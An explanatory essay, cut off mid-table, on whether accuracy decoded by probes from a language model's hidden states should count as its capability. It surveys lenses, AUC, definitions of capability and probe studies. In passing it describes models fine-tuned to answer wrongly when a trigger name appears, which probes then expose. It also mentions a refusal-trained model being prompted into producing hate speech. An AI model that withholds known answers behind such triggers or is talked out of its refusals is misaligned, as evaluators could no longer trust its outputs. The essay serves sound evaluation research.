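# Should Probe-Decoded Accuracy Count as a Language Model's Capability?

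## What do an output score and a probe score measure?

Evaluators usually estimate what a language model can do by asking it questions and marking its answers. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to pick the right answer from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its reply. Probe-decoded accuracy is the share of questions the probe gets right, whatever the model itself answers. The two methods often give different results. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions. The model chose the right option 56.7% of the time, while a probe reached 76.3% on the same questions. Researchers disagree about whether to count the higher figure when estimating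 what the model can do.

### From the question to the letter

Some of the questions used in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) are simple enough to follow step by step. One consists of a statement that an object is white, a question about its colour, and four options: (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black, (D) brown. The prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the model should print a letter next.

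Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes an incoming vector h and passes on h + F(h), where F is the computation that the layer learned in training. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, by nostalgebraist, describes a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers. Layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at the final bracket can reflect the question and all four options.

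After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the last token by an output matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The program then prints a token, often the one with the highest score, which here should be "A". A choice between two candidate tokens depends only on the difference between their scores, called the margin. If the candidates are YES and NO, the margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO, and a model that has to choose between them prints YES when the margin is above zero and NO when it is below.

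Wong and colleagues looked for where along this path the answer forms, using two open models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, and adding 2,365 school-science questions to the colour questions. At the line break after each option, the hidden state often carried a signal about whether that option was correct. By the line break after the last option, probes could read the winning option's position in the list. When they shuffled the letters and left the option texts in place, probes at that last line break still found the winning position but not the letter. Close to the point of printing, probes found the letter but not the position. A wrong letter may therefore come from a failure at either stage.

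Output accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly in its printed text, and it depends on the marking rule as well as the model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, another open model, for one-word verdicts on 1,200 logical conclusions. The model scored 84.8% when it could print anything, with 113 replies containing neither YES nor NO, but 94.3% when the researchers restricted its choice to those two tokens. Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats with different instructions, answer phrasings and option symbols, and kept the one under which the model spread its choices most evenly over the options. Otherwise, a bias toward one position could have been mistaken for a gap between probe and output.

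### How researchers train and test a probe

A probe starts from the same hidden states. Park and colleagues ran each question through the model and saved, at every layer, the hidden state at the last token before the letter. They paired each saved vector with the number of the correct option and trained a linear classifier on the pairs. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) writes out the usual formula:

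p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row per option, and b is a list with one number per option. The probe scores each option by taking a weighted sum of the entries of h, using that option's row of W as the weights, and adding that option's number from b. Softmax turns the four scores into probabilities, and the probe's answer is the option with the highest probability. Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts only W and b to lower the cross-entropy, which for each question is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct option.

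Even this simple classifier can easily overfit its training data. The hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B have roughly 4,000 entries, so W holds about 16,000 weights for a four-option test. Park and colleagues' training set for TruthfulQA had only 2,208 examples, counting each ordering of a question's options separately. With so many more weights than examples, a good score on the training set proves very little. Park and colleagues chose their probes and layers on 1,104 validation examples and reported accuracy on a separate test set. Villuri and colleagues used a stricter split. Their conclusions came from 30 logical structures, and they trained on 29 and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. Even on unseen questions, a high score can come from the probe itself rather than the model, so probe scores also need control baselines.

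What a probe measures depends on its labels. Park and colleagues trained a second probe on the same hidden states, using the model's own choice as the label instead of the correct option, and its accuracy often exceeded 90%. Both the correct answer and the answer the model is about to print are therefore decodable, meaning that a stated kind of classifier can predict them from hidden states. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a clearer example from earlier research on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell white discs from black ones scored between 62% and 75%, but accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Lee and colleagues argue that claims about what is decodable are well defined only for a stated model, layer, label and dataset. A low probe score may mean only that the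 researcher chose the wrong label.

### How a lens differs from a probe

A lens also reads hidden states from the middle of the network, but it isn't trained on correct answers. The simplest version is the logit lens from *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's output matrix, normally used after the last layer, to the hidden state from an earlier layer, which is possible because all the hidden states have the same length. If U is the output matrix and norm is a rescaling step, the model's final scores are U · norm(h), where h is the last layer's hidden state. The logit lens computes the same expression with h from, say, layer 20, which gives next-token scores as if the network had stopped there. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the text broke off after "model with 175", and the actual next word was "billion". GPT-2's middle layers favoured "million", and its last layers favoured a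 comma.

A model's middle layers aren't trained for the logit lens, and its readout can mislead. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured how much the lens's average output differs from the model's own. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits. Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction at each layer. It computes U · norm(Ah + c), with A and c fitted to reproduce the model's own final scores as closely as possible.

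A tuned lens differs from a probe mainly in its training target. A probe is trained on the correct answers, so it can learn to identify a right answer that the model never outputs. A tuned lens is trained on the model's final output, right or wrong, and Belrose and colleagues point out that this gives it no incentive to learn anything beyond what the model has learned. A lens reading also doesn't determine what later layers will predict. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a token ranked first at layer 10 may lose that rank in later layers.

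### Accuracy and AUC

Papers on probes report results in two similar-looking measures, accuracy and AUC ("area under the curve"). Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so it requires a rule for turning scores into answers, such as a cutoff at zero or picking the highest-scoring of four options. AUC needs no such rule because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (a true conclusion, say) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the AUC, but it may greatly reduce accuracy if the cutoff stays at zero.

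If a model's margins were 4 and 3 for two true conclusions and 2 and 1 for two false ones, its AUC would be 1, because both true conclusions outrank both false ones. But all four margins are above zero, so the model would answer YES every time and its accuracy would be 50%. Villuri and colleagues found a similar result in the model Qwen3-0.6B. It answered YES to all 1,200 of their conclusions, half of which followed from the premises, so its accuracy was 50%, but its margins had an AUC of 0.887. The probe had an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%.

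The probe's 0.964 is an AUC, which measures how well it ranks answers, while the model's 50% is the share it gets right, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. On the same metric, the probe leads by about 40 points in accuracy but by only 0.076 in AUC. The accuracy gap includes the effect of a badly placed cutoff, which the AUC gap leaves out. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports AUC alongside accuracy at both a fixed and a tuned cutoff, so readers can see how much the cutoff matters.

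A probe can also have perfect top-1 accuracy but an AUC well below 1. Wong and colleagues used questions with one right option and three wrong ones, and reported both AUC over all the options and top-1 accuracy, the share of questions in which the right option gets the highest score. Suppose a probe gives the right option 9 and the wrong ones 8, 7 and 6 in one question, and gives the right option 3 and the wrong ones 2, 1 and 0 in another. Its top-1 accuracy is 100% because it puts the right option first both times. But its AUC is 0.75, because the right options score higher than the wrong ones in only 9 of the 12 comparisons across both questions. The 3 is lower than the 8, 7 and 6. Chance is 0.5 for AUC and 25% for top-1 accuracy with four options.

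### An invented test of 200 questions

The probe-output gap is probe accuracy minus output accuracy on the same questions, so both scores use the same unit. The example below uses invented numbers. A model takes a test of 200 four-option questions, and a probe trained on other questions reads the model's hidden states during the test.

| | Probe right | Probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 100 | 10 | 110 |
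| Model wrong | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Output accuracy is 55% and probe accuracy is 75%, a gap of 20 points, or 40 questions. This is a net figure, since the probe is right on 50 questions that the output gets wrong and wrong on 10 that the output gets right. The two percentages are not enough to determine this split. With 110 right answers from the output and 150 from the probe, both could be right on anywhere from 60 to 110 questions, and the probe alone could be right on anywhere from 40 to 90. It is therefore useful that Park and colleagues also report agreement, the share of questions on which probe and model pick the same option. For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA it was 62.1%. In the invented test it would be between 50% and 70%, depending on how often the two pick the same wrong option on the 40 questions that neither gets right.

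Random guessing would get 22 or 23 of the model's 90 errors right, so a probe that gets 50 of them right does better than chance. Adding the 10 questions that only the model got right to the probe's 150 gives 160, or 80%, but achieving that score would require knowing in advance when to trust the probe or the model.

The dispute is about the 50 questions that only the probe gets right. Those who would credit the model with these answers argue that an output score can miss what a model knows. *RepProbe* (2026), a study of video models that miscount repeated actions, argues that a linear probe has no more capacity than the model's own output layer, which is also a linear map on the same hidden state. It concludes that if the probe finds the count and the printed answer is wrong, the fault is in the output pathway. *Structured but Silent* (2026) likewise describes generation as a channel that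 can lose information. Sceptics reply that a probe score can credit a model with information it cannot use, since the probe, unlike the output layer, got its weights from an answer key for this task. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that probes test whether information is present, regardless of whether the model uses it, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) stresses that success in probing a state does not entail success in predicting behaviour. Villuri and colleagues accept that the gap is real but think "hidden" is mostly the wrong word for it, because in their tests the output scores already contained most of what the probe found. Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* argues that the benchmark and the probe can both be correct, and that a capability claim has to state which of them it rests on. The right choice depends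 partly on what one means by capability, and it may affect a safety decision. If the 200 questions tested for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and a developer required extra safeguards above 70%, the probe score of 75% would trigger them and the output score of 55% would not.

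## What does it mean for a model to have a capability?

In the invented test of 200 questions, the model printed the right letter 110 times, and a probe found the right option on 50 of the questions the model got wrong. People can agree on those counts and still disagree about what the model can do, because "capability" has no settled definition. *Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, and criticises evaluators for treating a benchmark's scores as measurements of capability without specifying what the word means for that benchmark.

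The simplest definition is based only on behaviour. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a model's consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. Items in a group share a background condition, a type of task, a way of solving it and a constraint on the output. By this definition, the model failed the 50 questions because it printed the wrong letter each time. But it failed at answering this type of question with a letter, and it might do well in another group, where it can write the answer out. The definition also rules out crediting or faulting a model one question at a time, since a single right answer may be luck, so the 50 questions matter only if they belong to a pattern that would hold on the next 200.

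### Succeeding when it tries

A person who can swim still has that ability while sitting on the beach. Since the early twentieth century, philosophers have tried to explain this by saying that a person can do X if they would do X if they tried. The conditional analysis of model abilities adapts this idea to machine learning. On this analysis, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X.

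To apply this, an evaluator first decides what counts as doing X. This decision, called the operationalisation construct, provides a set of queries and a success condition for each. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the success condition is that the output equals the sum, 57. The same query can be worded as different prompts, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The wording is one of the background conditions, along with any worked examples in the prompt, the tokenizer and the rule for picking tokens from the model's scores. The evaluator may vary all of these to find a combination under which the model does well.

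One test of whether a model is "trying" to do X uses only its behaviour, and the word implies nothing about a mind. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the evaluator alters something relevant to X, but not when the evaluator alters something irrelevant. Suppose a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34, and the model prints 57. The answer is right, but it would still be 57 if the evaluator replaced 23 with 24, so the model was following the instruction, not adding. The evaluator discards such outputs, right or wrong, and measures how often the model succeeds on the rest.

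The condition about trying is useful for models trained to refuse. If a model declines almost every request for hate speech but writes it once a user finds the right prompt, then under this analysis, training changed how often the model tries but did not remove the ability.

How to judge the 50 questions depends on why the model printed the wrong letter. An evaluator could reorder the options and ask again. If the model prints B wherever the right answer is, its output doesn't change when it should, and the 50 errors are not attempts to answer. Discarding only those errors would leave 110 right answers out of 150, raising accuracy from 55% to 73%. But the same test would also remove right answers that came from always printing B, along with some of the other 40 errors, so the final figure could be above or below 73%.

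If the model instead keeps choosing the same wrong option when the options are reordered, it is responding to content. It may be attempting the question and failing or, on a benchmark of popular misconceptions such as TruthfulQA, picking whatever people commonly say. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by adding questions on which the common belief is true. If the model is right on those and wrong wherever the common belief is false, "repeating common beliefs" explains its answers better than "answering correctly", and its errors would again not be attempts at the question.

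The probe's success doesn't change any of these verdicts. The model gets credit only if it reliably gives right answers under some set of background conditions, and discarding an error doesn't turn it into a right answer. However, proponents of the analysis point out that many capabilities require a model to track properties of its input, so a success condition could apply to the model's internal states while it processes a query. If an evaluator defined success as representing which option is right, the probe's 50 readings would be relevant evidence, but the evaluator would then be testing a different ability from giving the right answer. Which ability matters depends on the use. Someone who asks a chatbot for help needs the right answer in its text, because they don't see its internal states.

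The analysis has a known difficulty with perfect refusal. Suppose a model is trained so thoroughly that no prompt can get it to produce hate speech. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, yet most people would say the model had lost the ability. One fix, from the literature on human abilities, adds the requirement that some relevant action be practically available. For a language model, availability could mean the probability it gives to the strings that would count as doing X. In a four-option question the right letter always has some probability, so availability comes in degrees, and a right answer at 0.3 is far more available than one at 0.0001. This requirement makes the model's output scores relevant to its capability, but still not the probe's scores.

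### Definitions that look inside the model

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, built an internal readout into their definition of capability. They split each input x into an identifier, which determines the task, and the data, x_d, on which the model should perform it. A capability is a function f that assigns the correct value to the data. A model possesses it if, for every input x in a stated domain that shares one identifier, there is some layer l at which

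Read_l(M(x)) = f(x_d)

Here M is the model and Read_l is a linear readout from layer l. Jain and colleagues chose an intermediate readout to emphasise that a model can have a capability that doesn't show up in its input-output behaviour.

Under this definition, a correct reading counts regardless of what the model prints, so the 50 questions are eligible. The invented model still doesn't meet the definition, because the readout has to be right on every input in the domain and the probe is right on only 150 of 200. The wording would let an evaluator restrict the domain to those 150, but only after seeing the results. Jain and colleagues' example of a limited domain is an 8-bit adder, which adds 8-bit numbers correctly and overflows on larger ones. An engineer knows that limit in advance and so knows which sums to trust, whereas an evaluator who defines the domain as the questions the probe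 got right can't tell whether to trust the probe on a new question.

The definition also lets the layer differ from one input to the next, which gives a deep model many chances to be right. If the answers decoded from 32 layers were independent random guesses among four options, the probability that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.75³², or about 99.99%. Real layers are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a usable definition still has to fix the layer in advance, as Park and colleagues did with their validation examples. Jain and colleagues call their definition idealised and don't expect every capability of a pretrained model to fit it exactly.

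Jain and colleagues' experiments show why they wanted it. They worked with small models whose abilities they knew, in some cases because they had compiled a program directly into the weights. One program counted how often a certain letter appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned the model to count a different letter, and in some of the training data the new letter always appeared a fixed number of times more than the old one. If the difference is 3, the model can score well on that data by counting the old letter and adding 3. Given a string with four of the old letter and seven of the new, a model doing this computes 4, adds 3, and prints only the 7.

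Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. In their tests, removing a few weights or neurons could return a fine-tuned model to its original task. A linear probe could still retrieve the original answers, and a little more training on the original data quickly restored the old behaviour. In that setting, a probe that finds an answer the model doesn't output is strong evidence of a capability because the researchers know which computation produced the answer, which nobody knows for the 50 questions.

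Another internal definition is based on the computation itself rather than a readout. Researchers use "circuit" for a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. On this view, a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, even one that is inactive when the model answers. The definition appeals to people concerned with safety because an idle circuit could come back into use after fine-tuning. But it is hard to apply because circuits in large models are difficult to find. A probe shows that a hidden state predicts the right option, but doesn't identify the parts of the network that computed it. The 50 readings would be a good reason to look for a circuit, but researchers couldn't credit the model with the capability until someone found one.

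### Naming the readout

If a capability claim has to name its readout, as Oliver's Notes argues, the invented test supports two claims, one about the printed letters and one about the probe. The 50 questions support only the claim about the probe. The 10 questions that the model gets right and the probe gets wrong support only the claim about the printed letters, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that the probe simply detects more than the output shows. Oliver's Notes also allows for such cases, where a behaviour appears without any internal feature that current tools can read cleanly.

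Stating the readout does not explain why the two scores differ, and the reason affects what the model could do under other conditions. A later part of the network may lower the right answer's score, or the later layers may never convert the information into the form that the output matrix reads. The prompt's format may spread probability over several phrasings of the same answer, or refusal training may lead the model to decline to answer. A different prompt might well recover a refused answer, but might not help if the later layers never use the information. According to Oliver's Notes, distinguishing these causes requires a causal test. For instance, if a particular component suppresses the answer, switching it off should raise the answer's probability.

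This approach is hard to fault as a way of reporting results, and researchers could adopt it whatever they believe about capability. But the developer with the 70% threshold still has to act on one of the two scores, and labelling both correctly doesn't determine which.

### Competence and performance

Linguistics has a precedent for crediting a speaker with more than their behaviour shows. Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in real situations. Real speech contains false starts and slips, so Chomsky built his theory around an ideal speaker with no memory limits or distractions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky*, he broke with earlier linguists, who studied language as behaviour, by studying it as a kind of knowledge, often unconscious. If competence is internal, reading a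 model's hidden states looks like a natural way to measure it.

But Chomsky also said that linguists studying competence have to work out, from the data of performance, which rules the speaker has mastered and puts to use. A probe's score fits this description poorly, because it doesn't come from performance and doesn't show whether the model's later layers use what the probe reads.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, using examples from developmental and comparative psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may simply have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore used puppet shows, which require no hand control, and found that babies stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that the babies knew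 about gravity all along. Researchers made a similar adjustment for chimpanzees, which don't learn to speak even when raised among English speakers, perhaps because their vocal tracts are wrong for it. They taught one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its syntax, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

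In both cases the researchers removed a suspected obstacle and observed behaviour again. They didn't train a decoder on brain recordings and credit the baby or the chimpanzee with the decoder's answers. The distinction therefore supports testing a model under better conditions more directly than counting a probe's score as a capability.

A defender of probes could reply that psychologists already accept indirect readings, since a stare isn't an answer either. The closest equivalent in a language model is probably the probability it gives to a piece of text. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe an experiment by Hu and Frank on grammar. Asking a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence tests both its grammar and its ability to make explicit judgements about grammar. Comparing the probabilities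 the model gives to the two sentences avoids the second demand, and it often produced better results. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that, if models have competence at all, researchers should look for it in these probabilities and treat prompted answers as performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that a model may show competence in its probabilities even if it can't reply in the format of a false-belief test, which tests reasoning about other people's mistaken beliefs.

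The model's own probabilities are more like the baby's stare than a probe is. Researchers decide beforehand what a longer stare or a higher probability will mean, whereas they fit a probe's weights to an answer key. So this precedent supports using the model's probabilities, and it would support counting the 50 questions to the extent that those probabilities also favour the right option.

Millière and Rathkopf define competence without using the word "knowledge", as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers too often treat a model's failure as proof that it lacks the competence, when something else may have caused the failure. One possible cause is testing people and models under different conditions. In an earlier study, people beat models at grammar in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions,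 training and feedback. With a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

A model may also fail because it has too little computation to work with. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its hidden state repeatedly before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few rounds of refinement it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Memorised answers can also interfere with a general method. Small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, can develop such a method and still get test items wrong until later training removes the memorised answers.

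Of these examples, the interference case most strongly supports looking inside a model, because the general method existed in the network before its outputs reflected it. But in that case, researchers had identified the method itself, and the network's answers eventually improved.

Each kind of obstacle suggests a way to test the 50 questions. If the obstacle is the letter format, the model should do better when it can answer in words. If the model needs more computation, written reasoning should help. If a competing process interferes, disabling it should help. Any question the model then gets right is evidence of competence from the model's own answer. The probe shows which questions are worth another attempt. If thorough attempts all fail, the case looks more like Nim's than the babies'.

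Fairness is another argument for leniency toward models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the habit of excusing people's mistakes as performance errors while counting every mistake against a model. By that reasoning, it might be reasonable to forgive some of the model's 90 errors, particularly any caused by interference. But comparing the probe's 75% with a human score of 70% still wouldn't show that the model is better, because the people took the test without a decoder.

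### Where the model ends

Whether the probe's answers belong to the model also depends on where the model ends. Proponents of the conditional analysis start from the narrowest boundary, the function that turns a list of tokens into next-token scores. That function needs a tokenizer and a rule for choosing tokens before it can exchange text with anyone, and a commercial product may add hidden instructions, filters and tools. Under the proponents' "fixed point" rule, it makes sense to treat a component as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all evaluations, and to treat whatever evaluators vary as a background condition. The proponents accept that this rule is largely a convention, and choose it because it suits how people test models.

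By this rule, a research probe is not part of the model, because researchers train a new one for each task, layer and set of labels. Park and colleagues, for example, used two different probes on the same unchanged model.

The probe doesn't fit well among the background conditions either. A prompt changes the model's input, and a sampling rule changes how its scores become text, but a probe bypasses those scores and produces its own answer. It also adds outside information, which for Llama 3.1 8B is about 16,000 weights fitted to correct answers. That alone can't disqualify it, since worked examples in a prompt also contain correct answers, as does the data used to set a cutoff. A cutoff is a single fitted number, and one would have made the always-YES Qwen model's verdicts useful. The difference between one fitted number and 16,000 is a matter of degree, and none of these definitions sets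 a limit.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives a broader definition. It counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, "model surgery" or fine-tuning on far less data than was used in pretraining can make it perform the task, provided the technique uses capabilities already latent in the model and doesn't add new ones. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, so its output in that setting understated its capability.

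An engineer could edit the model to give the probe's answers. If the probe reads the last layer, the engineer could copy its weights into the rows of the output matrix for A, B, C and D, with a small adjustment for the added constants. The edited model would favour the probe's choice, including on the 50 questions. For a probe on a middle layer, the engineer would also need a connection that skips the layers in between. On the Codex paper's definition, the original model gets credit for the capability if the new weights only harness what was already there. Proponents of the conditional analysis would call the edited network a new model, as they do after any fine-tuning, but would accept its success as indirect evidence about the old one if the change took little training. On both views, how much credit the original model gets depends on how much of the probe's 75% accuracy comes from the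 probe's own training.

The Codex paper also describes a way to establish a capability without model surgery. A model is capable of X if it can solve another task that it could solve only by doing X. Suppose one of the 50 questions asks which of four metals melts at the lowest temperature, and the model picks the wrong one. If it reliably solves longer problems that require knowing the right metal, it has the capability even though it answered that question incorrectly.

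A company could deploy the model and probe together, for example as a quiz service that always prints the probe's choice. Evaluators would find the same probe in place every time, so the fixed point rule would make it part of the system, and the system's output accuracy would be 75%. Anyone with an open model's weights and enough labelled questions could build something similar, so people may be able to do things with a model that the model can't do alone. That possibility deserves some weight in the weapons test from the invented example. However, the probe only returns a number from 1 to 4, so it can choose among answers that someone has already written but can't write instructions.

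## How much do probes recover that models fail to say?

The invented test had a probe-output gap of 20 points. In published experiments, the gap ranges from below zero to about 38 points, depending heavily on the kind of question.

### Early comparisons

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) compared probes on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older open models, with the models' own answers. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The GPT-J probe beat the model by less than one percentage point on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from web searches, and by 4.5 points on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, the probe scored 71.0% and the model 50.4%. Liu and colleagues suspected that better prompts would have changed the pattern of disagreements between probes and models, especially on CREAK.

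They traced much of the probes' advantage to calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. The probes were well calibrated, but GPT-J's own probabilities were poorly calibrated on two of the three datasets. Most disagreements arose when either the probe or the model had low confidence. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, which earlier researchers had compared to deception, were common only on CREAK. On BoolQ and SciQ, cases where only the model was right were nearly as common as cases where only the probe was right.

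Some of the gap also reflected a difference in training, because the probes were trained on labelled examples while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but stayed 1.7 points behind on BoolQ.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) avoided part of this problem by building models whose knowledge they could check. They fine-tuned eight open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition data, for example, a sum counted as correct under Bob's rule only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers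 then trained probes on Alice prompts alone and tested them on Bob prompts.

The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful contexts, where the prompt mentions Alice, and untruthful ones, where it mentions Bob. It recovered 75% when it was trained on the easiest quarter of each dataset's questions and tested on the hardest quarter. In that harder test, AUC against the truth was 0.53 for a readout of Bob's answers, 0.79 for the best probe on Bob prompts, and 0.87 for a readout of the truth from Alice prompts. This is good evidence that a probe can find right answers that a model has learned to withhold, since the same model gives them when the prompt mentions Alice. However, the researchers created these errors on purpose, and ordinary errors may have other causes.

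### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge in models that nobody had trained to err. They needed a measure of knowledge that would treat output probabilities and hidden states alike, so they asked how well each could rank possible answers. For a given question, they paired every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one. Their measure, K, depends on the method that scores the answers:

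K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K resembles AUC, but it compares only answers to the same question, so a method gains nothing by scoring every answer high on easy questions and low on hard ones.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how four methods scored six possible answers, using the model Gemma 2 9B. "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" both count as correct.

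| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Same, adjusted for length | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
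| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. When answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The researchers also showed the model the question with a proposed answer and measured the probability that it judged the answer correct. Ranking by that probability gives a K of 5/8, with no credit for a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is 1.

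A perfect K doesn't require confident scores. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it would have rejected all six answers, including the two correct ones. "Volvo" scored only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every score based on output probabilities. Nobody can test every possible score, so they used the three in the table. The verdict score was the best of the three throughout. It is a form of the margin, taken between two verdict tokens.

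The researchers tested three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for someone's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Each had a single clear answer that was hard to guess. For every question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each model, used another language model to mark them, and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them.

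The probe was a linear classifier that read the model's hidden state for a question-answer pair and estimated whether the answer was correct. Its 2,000 training questions shared no facts with the test questions. The researchers chose training questions the model could already answer, and paired its right answer to each with a wrong one also sampled from the model. Otherwise the probe might have learned to recognise which questions the model knew about, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

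The probe's K was higher than the best output-based K for all three models on all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, and was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. A relative gap of 40% means, for instance, that the output-based K is 0.50 and the probe's K is 0.70. It doesn't mean that the model would answer 40% more questions correctly.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. When Gekhman and colleagues also required that no sample be correct in any wording and that the model give the reference answer a probability below 1%, 7.2% of the questions remained, or about one in eight of those on which every sample was wrong. Most of these cases are unlikely to be luck. The spouse questions, for example, averaged more than 200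 wrong candidates each, and a random ordering with 200 wrong candidates would put the true answer first only about 0.5% of the time.

The probe could pick out these answers only because the researchers had added them to the list, so its success doesn't show that the model can produce them. Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among only the model's own samples. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and the probe's choices 23.7%. Choosing the sample with the highest output probability, without the probe, gave 22.3%. Adding the reference answer to the list raised the probe's score to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer.

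A larger gap in K also did not mean a larger gain in accuracy. Gemma had the largest gap but improved only from 22.7% to 23.7%, while Llama had the smallest and improved from 22.1% to 25.4%. The probe also missed many correct answers, since a perfect judge choosing from the same samples would have scored 44.3% on average.

A probe may also pick up clues in the wording of an answer. Villuri and colleagues report that, when models write their own answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible text can match or beat probes on hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues' three output-based scores all come from the model, so they don't rule out the possibility that the probe uses such clues. Useful clues should be harder to find, though, among answers of the same type to the same question.

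### Which multiple-choice tests show a gap?

Park and colleagues ran their probes on 11 multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy of two models' own answers and the gap, in percentage points, between that and the probes' accuracy.

| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy | Gap | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Popular misconceptions | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
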